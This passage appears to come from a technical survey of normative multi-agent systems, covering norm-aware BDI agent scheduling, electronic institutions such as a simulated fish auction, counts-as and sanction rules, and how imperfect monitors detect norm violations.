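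The number of steps is roughly the number of jobs multiplied by the latest deadline. An agent scheduling 50 plans over a week, measured in minutes, would need about 500,000 steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. In milliseconds, the unit that N-2APL's implementation uses, it would need about 30 billion. A designer could therefore use numerical priorities by measuring time in units of about a minute, rounding durations up and deadlines down. The agent could also subtract the penalty for breaking a prohibition from the value of the plan that breaks it. Jansen and colleagues' own faster version helps only when there are more jobs than units of time, which would be unusual for an agent.

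If even this took too long, the designer could settle for an approximate answer. *Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs via (max,+)-Convolutions* (2022) notes that the problem has a fully polynomial time approximation scheme, which can get as close to the best value as the designer wants, though closer answers take more computing time.

### Prohibitions with deadlines and other obstacles

Time-limited prohibitions are a more serious obstacle. A plan that breaks a permanent prohibition will break it no matter when the agent starts. If the prohibition ends at a known time, the agent may be able to comply by starting later, so the plan has an earliest start time as well as a deadline.

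Suppose a reviewer must not open a paper before hour 1 and must return a 2-hour review by hour 3. The reviewer also has a 4-hour task due at hour 10. Starting the task immediately would make the review late, so the reviewer can meet both deadlines only by waiting an hour, writing the review, and then starting the task. An agent in this position has to consider when to stay idle, and the earliest-deadline rule no longer always finds a feasible schedule when one exists.

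Alechina and colleagues proved that this version is equivalent to a scheduling problem that is strongly NP-complete. This means that it remains hard even when all the numbers are small, so rounding times to the nearest minute would not rescue it. They also showed that three of N-2APL's restrictions on plans are necessary:

| Restriction removed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A plan must be either wholly atomic or not atomic at all | The atomic part of a plan cannot start until the earlier parts have finished, which leads to the same strongly NP-complete problem |
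| Atomic plans can run alongside ordinary ones | The agent has to divide ordinary plans into groups that run between atomic ones, which is an NP-hard problem |
| Actions in the outside world can run in parallel | A plan's duration depends on what else the agent is doing, which again leads to the strongly NP-complete problem |

In the first and third cases, the agent could avoid the hard problem by ignoring the detailed timings, but it might then commit to plans it later has to abandon, even though its goals and norms have not changed.

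The restriction on prohibitions limits which norms an agent can handle. The earthquake planner by Shams and colleagues accepts time-limited prohibitions, but it isn't guaranteed to produce an answer quickly.

### Durations and sanctions in practice

N-2APL assumes that every plan takes a fixed time that the agent knows in advance. In the reviewing example, if the major review took three and a half hours instead of three, the agent would reach hour 5 with neither review finished. If it had known the true duration, it would have rejected the major review as impossible and completed the minor one.

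A programmer could add a safety margin to each estimate, but the agent would then sometimes drop duties it could have met. Better estimates would help more. Vikhorev (2011), in *Real-time guarantees in high-level agent programming languages*, relates the kind of environment an agent works in to execution-time profiles for its actions and plans. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes agents that run their tasks on a real-time operating system and track each plan's progress. Neither approach can make the length of a negotiation or a family emergency predictable. The assumption that durations are predictable suits a robot repeating a measured task much better than an agent that depends on other people.

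The assumption about sanctions is stronger than it looks, even though the agent only has to rank them. Alechina and colleagues argue that an agent may know that a late review for a major conference is worse than one for a workshop, without knowing how it compares with two late workshop reviews. But an ordinal scale makes the conference review more important than any number of workshop reviews. This is reasonable when the top priority is a person's safety and the others are minor inconveniences, but it is a poor fit for fines, which are already amounts of money.

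### Norms that the programmer did not expect

N-2APL can schedule an obligation only if the agent has a plan to bring about the state that the obligation requires. In many BDI programs, programmers write plans for particular norms they know in advance, so the agent ignores any others. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) lets an agent use its existing plans when it first encounters a norm at run time.

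Their example is a robot that serves beer in a pub. A fire alarm goes off, and an institution sends the robot an obligation to be at the exit, position (0, 0), by time 115. The robot has no plan for responding to fire alarms or to this obligation. N-Jason handles it in three steps:

1. **Find the required event.** The program extracts "be at (0, 0)" from the obligation and searches the plan library for it. The robot has a general plan for moving to any position, so the program accepts the obligation.
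2. **Choose a plan.** The program selects a version of the movement plan that works in the current situation.
3. **Schedule it.** The program compares the plan's deadline and priority with those of the robot's other tasks. The obligation has a priority of 100 and the beer orders have priorities of 10 or 20, so the robot heads for the exit before starting its next order.

The scheduler extends the one in *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011). It differs from N-2APL's scheduler because it is built on Jason, which runs plans in a single thread rather than in parallel.

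In the fire alarm example, the obligation only requires the robot to reach the exit. The next beer order stays in the schedule, so after reaching the exit the robot would go back into the building to deliver the beer. To keep the robot outside, the institution would have to add a duty to stay at the exit or a prohibition on returning.

The priority of 100 comes from the institution's message, so an institution that sends N-Jason a large enough number can override all of the agent's goals. This weakens the agent's ability to decide for itself whether to comply. In N-2APL, by contrast, the agent's programmer decides how important each sanction is.

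The method also depends on the institution and the robot using the same terms. If the institution had sent an obligation to "evacuate", the search would have found nothing, even though the robot was able to leave. *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) adds that the method may produce behaviour that surprises the agent's programmer. The researchers built a prototype, but they describe the pub example as extremely simple.

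### Connecting N-2APL to an organisation

N-2APL began as a specification with no working interpreter. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues built the first one in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* and connected it to 2OPL, a language for programming the organisation that issues norms and applies sanctions. The two exchange information through a tuple space, a shared store of records that programs can read, add to and watch for changes. When a norm's condition becomes true, 2OPL writes the new obligation or prohibition into the store, and the store notifies the agent concerned. The agent schedules its plans and records the effects of its actions in the store. 2OPL checks those records for violations and applies any sanctions. To keep scheduling tractable, the researchers did not allow prohibitions to have deadlines.

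A demonstration of the system uses GeoSense, a game in which players search for a truck carrying radioactive waste. The truck's agent has two minutes to reach position (2, 2) and one minute to drop part of its load. It loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. The programmer assigned priority 3 to reaching the position, 4 to avoiding the loss of points and 5 to dropping the load, with lower numbers meaning higher priority. The agent will therefore cross the forbidden area to reach (2, 2), but not to drop its load.

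Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, reports that in the working version of N-2APL, an agent could recognise a forbidden state only while carrying out a plan, not while scheduling it. The agent could therefore drop other duties to make time for a plan, then discover partway through that the plan broke a more important prohibition. The proof that N-2APL agents are rational does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent checks for prohibitions first. Any goal without a stated priority also gets the highest one, so a programmer who forgets to rank a goal places it above almost every norm.

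Only software agents played this version of GeoSense, although the researchers had planned to add people. Dybalova abandoned the game after frequent GPS errors in trials, since norms about where players may go require accurate player locations.

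## Building the institution that governs the agents

In GeoSense, 2OPL issued and enforced the norms from outside the agents' programs. In an open system, other people write the agents and can change them at any time, so a designer who wants guarantees has to build them into the software around the agents. That software has to handle both norm-aware agents and agents that have no representation of norms.

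### Blocking a violation or responding to it

For each rule, the designer can choose regimentation, like the station gate, or enforcement, like the inspector and the fine. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, summarise Tina Balke's taxonomy, which divides both options further. A designer can regiment a rule by mediation or by hard-wiring. Mediation routes every message and every use of a resource through a trusted program that stops the illegal ones. Hard-wiring changes the agents' own beliefs and goals to fit the rule. This requires access to the agents' internal states, so it rarely suits an open system.

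Enforcement varies with who notices the violation and who responds. An agent may notice its own violation and sanction itself. The other party to a deal may notice a breach and either retaliate or take the case to a judge. If an outsider notices, the response may come from the whole community or from the institution's officials.

### The fish market as an electronic institution

Electronic institutions rely mainly on mediation. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, Noriega describes how the fish auction at Blanes works with human participants. Boats unload their catch in a hall. The auction house labels each box with its weight, variety and quality, and sells the boxes in the order the boats entered port. It admits only buyers with enough credit. An auctioneer starts at a high price and rapidly calls lower ones until a buyer says "mine". The house then charges the buyer, takes a commission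 and pays the fisherman.

The electronic version needs extra rules for breaking ties between software buyers. Two programs with the same buying strategy may bid at the same moment, and if the auctioneer just restarts at a higher price, they may keep tying indefinitely.

d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, specify a simplified auction in which ties never occur. Like other electronic institutions of this type, it starts with a shared language and a set of roles. The auctioneer can inform buyers of an offer, a sale or a withdrawal, and a buyer can commit to a bid. The roles are buyer, seller, auctioneer, supervisor, accountant, and one administrator each for buyers and sellers. An agent can't be the auctioneer and a buyer at the same time. Every action in the institution is a message, so a physical act such as handing over a box has an effect only if a message represents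 it.

The agents exchange these messages in scenes, which are structured conversations. A scene specifies who may say what at each point. The auction scene admits one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers, and it moves between five states:

| Current state | What happens | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Auctioneer offers a box | None | Bidding |
| Bidding | Buyer bids | Credit covers the price | Winner declaration |
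| Bidding | Buyer bids | Credit is too low | Bidding |
| Bidding | 200 milliseconds pass and the price drops one step | No valid bid | Call price |
| Call price | Auctioneer calls the new price | Price is above the seller's reserve | Bidding |
| Call price | Auctioneer withdraws the box | Price has reached the reserve or gone below it | End |
| Winner declaration | Auctioneer announces the sale | None | End |

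Links between scenes control where agents can go next. A buyer who leaves the auction can go to the accountant's office, or to the exit if they have no purchases to settle. Another link closes the market. Once the supervisor decides to close, the auctioneer, the accountant and both administrators must all reach this link before any of them can leave, so the market stays open if one is missing.

The last component is a set of normative rules, which create duties that carry over from one scene to another. For example, an agent that accepts an offer in one scene must send a payment message in a later one. The simplified fish market doesn't need this duty, because the software deducts the price from the buyer's credit as soon as the auctioneer announces the sale, so the buyer can't fail to pay.

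### One bid passes through AMELI

In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues describe a program that runs institutions like this one. AMELI loads the specification from a file, so the same program can run a fish market or any other institution specified in the right format. Four kinds of internal agent run the institution. An institution manager admits agents and starts scenes. Each scene has a scene manager, and each link has a transition manager. Every outside agent has a governor and can communicate with the rest of the institution only through it.

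Suppose the auctioneer has called €45 for a box of hake, and a buyer agent with €50 of credit wants it:

1. The agent sends its governor a request to bid €45.
2. The governor checks the form of the message. It answers that the message is correct, incorrect or unintelligible, and forwards a correct one to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager compares the bid with the current state of the scene. The scene is in the bidding state, the sender is a buyer, the price matches and the credit is sufficient, so the bid is valid.
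4. The scene manager moves the scene to winner declaration and sends the bid to the auctioneer's governor, which passes it to the auctioneer.
5. The buyer's governor reports that the bid succeeded.

When the auctioneer announces the sale, the buyer's credit falls to €5.

If the bid had arrived after the 200 milliseconds were up, the scene would have been in the call price state, in which no buyer may bid. The scene manager would have rejected the message before it reached the auctioneer, and the governor would have told the agent why. In a demonstration by Esteva and colleagues that used a different type of auction, AMELI blocked an order in this way when a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at €18.

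AMELI can't make an agent send a required message, so for each normative rule the governor runs two simpler rules. One adds a duty to the agent's record when the triggering message occurs, and the other removes the duty when the agent fulfils it. The governor notifies the agent each time, and the agent can request a list of its outstanding duties.

A norm-aware agent could use that list, but the list lacks some of what the agent needs. AMELI records a duty as an agent, a message and the scene in which the agent must send it. Unlike the reviewing norm of Alechina and colleagues, this record has no deadline or sanction, so a duty that the agent ignores stays on the list. The designer can pressure the agent by closing the exit until it has paid, but this doesn't affect an agent that doesn't need to leave.

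In *MANET*, Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher criticise governors on other grounds, arguing that representing every part of the infrastructure as a communicating agent requires a lot of computation. In their design, each institution is a bounded space within the agents' environment, and the space itself compares events with the norms that apply there. Agents can inspect those norms before deciding whether to join. They can also break the norms, and the space then applies the sanction.

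### What ISLANDER can verify before anything runs

Designers draw scenes and links in a graphical tool called ISLANDER. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, list four checks that it carries out on a finished design:

- **Integrity:** every element that the design refers to exists.
- **Liveness:** agents can't get stuck between scenes, every role can reach the scenes meant for it, and agents can always reach the final scene.
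- **Protocols:** within a scene, every state is reachable from the start and has a path to an end, and the messages belong to the shared language.
- **Normative rules:** an agent with a duty to send a message can reach the scene where it has to send it.

The fourth check is especially useful to someone designing norms. For example, it would catch an institution that obliges buyers to pay at the accountant's office but has no route from the auction to that office.

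These checks cover only the structure of the design, so an auction can pass them and still fail. The table of states above follows d'Inverno and colleagues' explanation of their auction, but their formal version contains two slips. It lets the auctioneer withdraw a box only when the price exactly equals the reserve. Suppose the reserve is €40, the price is €42 and the step is €5. The next price is €37, which is too low to call and not equal to the reserve. The auctioneer then has no legal move, and because buyers can leave only when the auction ends, everyone stays in the scene.

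The other slip is worse because it means no auction could ever have a winner. The auctioneer can announce a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve, but bidding takes place above it. Both slips are in the numerical conditions. The diagram still has an arrow from every state towards the end, so a check for missing paths would find nothing wrong.

A designer can look for such faults by running the institution with simulated agents, which Arcos and colleagues recommend as a second stage of verification. One simulated sale would reveal the faulty condition on sales, but the faulty condition on withdrawals would show up only if a price skipped past the reserve.

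d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that ISLANDER checks only some of the properties that their model requires, and that programmers have to build each new check into the tool by hand. They demonstrate a manual check on a scene that an auctioneer can enter but never leave. They had no automatic way to prove that a design made with the tool satisfies the whole model.

### Counts-as rules and sanctions in 2OPL

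In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues object that agents can never violate norms in AMELI, which limits their autonomy and the system's flexibility. This is slightly too strong, because a designer can include a foreseeable offence as a legal move with consequences. The full fish market does this for buyers who bid beyond their credit. The auctioneer restarts the round, and the buyer cannot return until the accounting office has reactivated the credit. But the designer has to draw a path for each such offence, and AMELI blocks any offence the designer did not foresee.

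Dastani and colleagues designed a language in which the programmer can choose between a barrier and a sanction for each rule. 2OPL, the organisation language from the previous section, comes from the same line of work and uses the same cycle. Each time an agent attempts an action, the program does the following:

1. It works out which plain facts would be true after the action.
2. It applies the counts-as rules to those facts to find any violations.
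3. If one of the violations has a special mark for regimentation, the program refuses the action and nothing changes.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the action and applies the sanction rules, which turn violations into new plain facts, such as a fine.

Their example is a railway station with two counts-as rules. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, and a sanction rule attaches a €10 fine to it. Being on the train without a ticket counts as a violation with the special mark. A passenger who arrives without a ticket might go through these steps:

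| Passenger's action | Violation that would follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the platform | Ordinary | The passenger is on the platform and has a €10 fine |
| Tries to board | Regimented | The program refuses |
| Buys a ticket | None | The passenger has a ticket, and the fine remains |
| Boards | None | The passenger is on the train |

The programmer could replace the barrier at the train door with a larger fine by changing the mark and adding a sanction rule. The agents' programs and the rest of the station would stay the same.

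The simple version of the language stores the fine as a fact that is either true or false, so a passenger who left and came back without a ticket would not get a second fine. The program also blocks any step that would make the facts contradict each other. If the programmer listed "not fined" among the starting facts, the fine for entering without a ticket would contradict it, and the program would keep the passenger out instead of fining them.

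Unlike the 2OPL used in GeoSense, this version has no deadlines, because it checks for violations only in the state that follows an action. Dastani and colleagues also assume that the program observes every action, though many real monitors miss some of what happens. In their language, every violation automatically leads to a sanction, as with a speed camera.

### JaCaMo and Moise notify agents of their duties

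JaCaMo combines the BDI language Jason with CArtAgO, which provides shared objects called artifacts in the agents' surroundings, and Moise, a model for describing organisations. The first part of a Moise description sets out the roles and groups, the second breaks the organisation's goals into smaller goals and bundles them into missions, and the third states which roles must or may take on which missions.

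Suppose a designer rebuilt the fish market this way, with a mission called "settle" that consists of paying for a box and collecting it. A norm obliges every winning buyer to commit to that mission. When a buyer wins, an artifact publishes an obligation that contains the agent's name, the norm, what the agent must do and the deadline. The agent perceives the obligation as an event, just as it would perceive a change in its surroundings. Once it commits to the mission, it receives a second obligation, to pay. It is obliged to collect the box only after it has paid, because the mission's goals are ordered.

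The agent's own plans determine what happens next. JaCaMo comes with ready-made plans that fulfil every obligation the agent receives, and an agent that uses them is obedient rather than norm-aware. A programmer could instead write plans for weighing the obligation against the agent's other goals, perhaps with the tree method of Winikoff and colleagues. If the agent has no plan for the obligation, it does nothing, and the artifact records the obligation as unfulfilled when the deadline passes.

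Dastani and colleagues complained that an earlier platform for Moise allowed violations but had no built-in response to them. Criado and colleagues describe how its successor, ORA4MAS, handles violations. Artifacts block some violations and detect others, and agents with a special role receive reports of the violations and judge them. A designer can therefore let the judging agent consider the circumstances when it decides on a sanction.

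Agents in ORA4MAS can communicate directly, without a governor in between, so the organisation has less control over what they say. D'Inverno and colleagues add that ORA4MAS can represent only the equivalent of a single scene, so it has no network of scenes like the one that leads a buyer from the auction to the accountant.

### InstAL computes the state of an institution

Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget used answer set programming, the technique behind Shams and colleagues' planner, to study institutions. Their language, InstAL, describes an institution as a set of facts that changes with each event. These facts include who has the power, permission or obligation to do something. The designer writes one kind of rule to define what an event counts as and another to define which facts it starts or ends. Given a sequence of events, a solver computes which facts hold after each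 one.

Suppose a fish market lets buyers pay at any time before it closes for the day. A buyer called Ana starts with both the power and the permission to bid:

| Event | What it counts as | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says "mine" at €45 | A winning bid | Ana must pay before the market closes |
| The market closes | The deadline for payment | Ana has violated the duty and loses permission to bid |
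| The next day, Ana says "mine" at €30 | A winning bid without permission | Ana has committed a second violation and owes another payment |

Ana's second bid is valid because she has lost her permission to bid but not her power to do so. If the designer had ended that power, saying "mine" would have had no effect, and the institution would have regimented the rule, making it impossible to break. Similarly, a priest who marries a couple against orders still has the power to marry them, which someone who was never a priest lacks.

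A designer can also leave the events unspecified and have the solver search for any sequence of a given length that leads to a bad result, such as a buyer keeping a box without paying and without breaking a rule. The check covers the meaning of the rules as well as their structure, so it could find a condition that makes every sale impossible. But the number of sequences grows quickly with length, and 10 possible events already give 100,000 sequences of five. A search limited to five events would also miss a fault that takes six to appear.

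InstAL does not run the auction. Other software has to supply it with events and pass the resulting duties to the agents.

### mWater and the water right sold twice

These platforms can respond only to what they observe. Criado and colleagues encountered this limit with mWater, a simulated market for water rights that they built with ISLANDER and AMELI. Farmers and other users negotiate at electronic trading tables, but they draw the water from real rivers and pipes, which the platform does not observe.

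Three of the market's rules together fail to ensure that water transfers are registered. A person may use water only with a right to it or a transfer agreement. The parties to a transfer must register it within 15 days and wait for the water authority's approval. However, a local rule leaves it to the parties to start the registration, and nothing forces them to.

Suppose A sells B the right to some water from June to August, and neither registers the sale. The market still lists A as the owner, so A sells the same right to C from July to September. C registers the purchase and gets approval. The institution has no sign that anything is wrong until July, when C opens the tap and finds no water because B is using it.

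Criado and colleagues added a grievance procedure for such cases. C files a complaint, and the institution summons B as the opponent and A as the seller. The parties can negotiate, with or without a mediator, or go to binding arbitration. If C chooses arbitration, B presents the first agreement and a jury compares the evidence with the rules. The jury finds that A and B failed to register their sale and that A sold the same right twice, and sanctions both.

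The procedure relies on the injured party to monitor for violations. This works when somebody suffers a loss and can tell who caused it, but it would not help if B's extra use slowly drained a reservoir that nobody was measuring. The procedure also rules out anonymous agents, because the institution must be able to identify every participant. Criado and colleagues describe their solution as incomplete, because it provides the stages of a hearing but not yet the methods for arguing a case, judging it or deciding whom to trust.

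The institution could have prevented part of this problem. A and B reached their agreement at one of its trading tables, so the software could have refused to let A sell the same months again. The researchers left this check out to reproduce a loophole that exists in Spain, where the authorities can't monitor every negotiation. The check would not have detected a deal made over the telephone, and the software can't control who opens a tap, whatever sales it has recorded.

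### From an abstract law to a concrete protocol

The fish market and the railway station have rules that a program can test. Laws are often much vaguer, because legislators want them to cover many cases and last a long time. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, but a protocol has to either allow or forbid each one.

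Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues worked on this problem in the 2000s, using organ transplants as one example. A regulation might prohibit a transplant database from containing personal data not strictly relevant to transplants. But a database has fields such as "age" and "blood group", not "personal data" or "strictly relevant".

They bridged the gap in stages. First, legal experts and designers agree on what the terms mean in this institution and write the result as counts-as rules, which hold only in a stated context. For example, age counts as personal data in national hospitals, but another institution may classify it differently. This is easier than interpreting the law in general, because the designer needs only one reading that is valid in one institution.

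Next, the designer adds what the institution needs in order to act on the norm. Suppose a hospital must record a compatibility test before it assigns an organ to a patient. The full entry for this norm has five parts:

- **Norm:** the hospital must record the test before assigning the organ.
- **Violation condition:** the hospital has assigned the organ and there is no test on record.
- **Detection mechanism:** an alarm that goes off when somebody tries to assign an organ.
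- **Sanction:** a report to the transplant authority.
- **Repair:** suspend the assignment and carry out the test.

The repair is separate from the sanction because punishing the hospital does not make the patient safer. With the alarm, the institution does not have to watch every action all the time. For deadlines, the researchers proposed a similar mechanism, a clock that sends a signal when time runs out.

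How the institution detects a violation depends on how hard it is to check:

| Type of check | What the institution can do |
|---|---|
| Quick and cheap for a computer | Check all the time |
| Possible with extra equipment | Add an alarm, a clock or more records |
| Possible for a computer, but slow | Check later, periodically or at random |
| Possible only for a person | Pass the case to somebody with the right knowledge |
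| Impossible to observe directly | Look for something observable that indicates a violation |

One of their examples is a rule that police officers should not hold more sensitive information than an investigation needs. A computer can't easily determine what an investigation needs, but it can require officers to state how each request will help the case and leave people to review the answers afterwards. This replaces the original rule with a different one, so an officer who writes a plausible reason complies with the protocol but may still break the law.

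In the last stage, the designer builds the norm into an ISLANDER-type institution. Constraints detect violations, and the institution's own agents are then obliged to carry out the sanction and the repair. This lets ISLANDER institutions respond to violations as well as block them. Dignum and colleagues later developed the OMNI framework, which, according to d'Inverno and colleagues, describes an organisation at three levels, from the abstract to the implemented. As with eFLINT, somebody still has to interpret the law, but a written record of each decision makes the system easier to update.

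### Choosing for each rule

A single institution can treat its rules in different ways. Noriega distinguishes the rules for interaction inside an auction from those that connect it to the physical world and those that give its results legal force. In the fish market, a reasonable designer might divide them as follows:

| Rule | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bid only while a price is open | Block other bids | Every bid passes through the institution |
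| Pay for the box | Deduct the price automatically | The auction house controls the buyer's credit |
| Collect the box at once | Charge for delays | Software can't make somebody pick up a box |
| Label the quality of the fish correctly | Inspect and hear complaints | Quality is a matter of judgement |
| Do not sell fish privately on the quay | Rely on contracts and complaints | The sale never reaches the institution |

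For the first two rules, regimentation is better. Every participant can be certain that the others will follow them, whoever wrote those agents, and the institution does not need to detect or punish violations. d'Inverno and colleagues recommend this approach for auctions, voting and electronic markets, where misconduct may do serious harm and participants need a third party they can trust.

However, the certainty applies to the rule as written, so a mistake in a regimented rule affects everyone. In the auction with the faulty reserve condition, an auctioneer who could see the problem could not withdraw the box, because the software would block the message. Under enforcement, the auctioneer could have withdrawn it and explained the violation later. Noriega notes that the designer fixes the rules of these strict institutions when specifying them, so correcting one requires a new specification.

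Some rules also need exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Noriega's examples include public procurement, in which officials have some discretion, and medical protocols, which doctors must be able to depart from when a patient's case is unusual. A hospital system that blocked every departure would prevent necessary exceptions as well as harmful mistakes. Enforcement lets the doctor act and has somebody who knows the circumstances judge the decision afterwards, but a careless doctor can do harm before that review. It is therefore a poor choice when breaking the rule would cause severe and irreversible harm and the rule has few legitimate exceptions.

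Criado and colleagues describe mixed systems that regiment the rules protecting the application's integrity. These systems use enforcement for norms that the software can't verify or that agents may have good reason to break. In one of them, a mediator blocks forbidden access to the organisation, and sanctions enforce the members' obligations.

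## Detecting violations with imperfect monitors

A rule that relies on enforcement has little effect if violations go undetected. The railway station program in the previous section observes every action, so it never misses a passenger without a ticket, but the water market could not observe who opened a tap. A monitor is the component that observes behaviour and determines whether agents kept the norms.

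### What a monitor observes and who runs it

The information available to a monitor depends partly on who owns the agents. An organisation that built its own agents can let a monitor read their goals and plans. In an open system the agents' programs are private, so the monitor must rely on external evidence such as messages, payments and sensor readings.

A monitor's evidence is often much more detailed than the norm. A station camera records a person walking, stopping and putting down a bag, but the rule forbids passengers to leave luggage unattended. Software must first combine the short events into a longer one, in which somebody arrives with a bag and leaves without it. Most research on monitoring agents skips this step and starts from facts that already use the norm's terms.

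A single monitor that receives every observation is the simplest to program. But if it fails, all enforcement stops. It also collects everybody's data in one place, which an attacker could target. Several monitors can divide the work, for example with one for each railway line. But they must exchange messages to find violations that involve more than one line, which delays detection. Agents can also monitor each other, if they have a reason to make the effort.

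### A norm as a check on a sequence of events

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a short algorithm for checking norms that have a condition, a requirement and a deadline, like the reviewing norm. The monitor goes through the events in order and keeps a single flag, which it turns on when the condition becomes true. For an obligation, it reports a violation if the deadline arrives while the flag is on and the agent has not met the requirement. For a prohibition, it reports a violation if the forbidden fact becomes true while the flag is on, and it turns the flag off at the deadline.

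The duty to hold a ticket for a whole ride is equivalent to a prohibition on being without one between boarding and leaving. Written as a state machine, the check looks like this:

| Current state | What the monitor observes | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off the train | Passenger boards with a valid ticket | Riding |
| Off the train | Passenger boards without a valid ticket | Violation |
| Riding | Ticket expires | Violation |
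| Riding | Passenger leaves | Off the train |
| Violation | Passenger leaves | Off the train |

Any other observation leaves the state unchanged. For a passenger whose ticket expires at the third stop but who stays on until the fifth, the monitor records a violation at the third stop. It records one violation per ride, so an operator who wanted to charge for every stop would have to add another transition.

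The algorithm resolves ties at the deadline in the agent's favor. A review that arrives in the same step as the deadline is on time, and it is not a violation if a ticket expires just as the passenger steps off.

This check takes time proportional to the number of events, and the monitor has to store only the flag. More expressive notations can require far more computing resources. Linear temporal logic, for example, lets a designer freely combine operators such as "always" and "until", but a state machine generated from a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula.

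### Histories that look the same

The state machine works only if the monitor can tell at every step whether the passenger has boarded, has a valid ticket or has left. An inspector who gets on at the third stop hasn't seen the earlier steps. Suppose one passenger bought a ticket before boarding, and another boarded without one and bought it by phone when the inspector appeared. Both now show a valid ticket. If tickets carried the time of purchase, the inspector could tell the two passengers apart.

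Alechina and colleagues describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer. Two states look the same if they give the same answers to all the questions, and two histories look the same if their states do at every step. For a history h and a norm n, the monitor's verdict is:

- **Violation**, if every history that looks like h breaks n.
- **Compliance**, if every history that looks like h keeps n.
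- **Undefined**, if some of them break n and others keep it.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if its verdict is never undefined. The inspector may be a perfect monitor for a duty to show a ticket on request but an imperfect one for a duty to hold a ticket throughout the ride. What a monitor can detect also depends on which histories are possible. If the railway sold tickets only at stations, nobody could buy one between stops, so an inspection would reveal more about what had happened earlier.

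Nils Bulling, Mehdi Dastani and Max Knobbout had analysed partial monitors in 2013, using a more general kind of norm. They allowed a norm to be any formula of linear temporal logic, and defined each monitor by the whole histories it could tell apart. They distinguished ideal, correct and faulty monitors. Roughly, an ideal monitor identifies exactly what happened, a correct one may leave several possibilities open but always includes the true one, and a faulty one can rule out what really happened.

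Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sufficient for a norm if it always detects violations correctly. A designer with a model of everything the agents could do can check this before the system runs. Bulling and colleagues showed that this check has no higher computational complexity than model checking for linear temporal logic, which is deciding whether a system satisfies a formula in that logic. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. In ordinary model checking, the exponential growth comes from the length of the formula. Most norms are short, but a model of many agents can be enormous.

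They also studied how to combine monitors. For example, one monitor might log who passes through the station gates while another records who buys a ticket. Neither record alone is enough to identify the passengers who travelled without paying, but the two together may be.

### Replacing a norm that nobody can check

Extra sensors may be too expensive, and sometimes no sensor can observe what the norm regulates. Alechina and colleagues therefore keep the monitor and replace the norm with the closest one that the monitor can check perfectly.

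In their example, cars on a ring road pass positions 1, 2 and 3, and must not exceed 60 mph on the way. Cars pass position 2 at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera there can tell only whether a car is doing more than 70, so 60 and 70 look the same. The closest norm it can check forbids driving at 80:

| Speed at position 2 | Under the original norm | Camera's verdict on the original norm | Under the replacement |
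|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Complies | Undefined | Complies |
| 70 mph | Violates | Undefined | Complies |
| 80 mph | Violates | Violation | Violates |

No driver who kept to the original limit gets a fine, but everyone who drives at 70 escapes one.

The method rewrites each part of the norm using only the questions that the monitor can answer. For any statement x, let x⁻ be a narrower version that is true only when the monitor's answers guarantee x, and let x⁺ be a broader version that is true whenever the answers leave x possible. With c for the condition, φ for what the norm requires or forbids, and d for the deadline, the replacements are:

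- An obligation ⟨c, O(φ), d⟩ becomes ⟨c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻⟩.
- A prohibition ⟨c, F(φ), d⟩ becomes ⟨c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺⟩.

Every change to the original norm favours the agent. Obligations and prohibitions apply only when their condition has certainly been met. Anything that might fulfil an obligation counts as fulfilling it, and its deadline is treated as passed only when it certainly has. A prohibition covers only what is certainly forbidden and ends as soon as its deadline might have arrived. Alechina and colleagues proved that any agent that violates the replacement norm has also violated the original, and that no other replacement in the same format with this property detects more violations.

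The designer could also write the speed limit as an obligation to pass position 2 at 60 mph. The broader version is an obligation to pass at 60 or 70 mph. The published example mistakenly gives the other category of speeds, so a programmer who copied it would oblige drivers to drive at 80 mph.

The proof does not limit how many violations the replacement norm misses. If the camera could not measure speed at all, the replacement would forbid nothing. The designer can choose between sensors by comparing the norms they would support. For example, on a long motorway, a few accurate cameras amount to a ban on speeding near a camera, while many cheap ones amount to a higher speed limit along more of the road.

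Erring in the agent's favour makes sense when a report leads directly to a punishment. If a report only leads to an inspection, a designer might prefer to report every possible violation. On the ring road, that would mean stopping every car, since the camera can never rule out a violation.

Alechina and colleagues argue that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are really in force when they decide whether to comply. But the replacement norm gives an agent that treats a fine as a price a reason to drive at 70. An agent that puts obligations before its desires would have kept to the original limit of 60 without a camera, but only if it knew about that limit. The designer would do better to publish the original norm and use the replacement to decide when to impose fines.

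The calculation can be slow, because a monitor with k questions may have to distinguish as many as 2ᵏ types of state. Ten questions give at most 1,024 types, but 30 can give more than a billion. Alechina and colleagues showed that the problem is inherently hard, assuming a standard hypothesis in cryptography. But the designer has to solve it only when the norm or the sensors change, not while the system is running.

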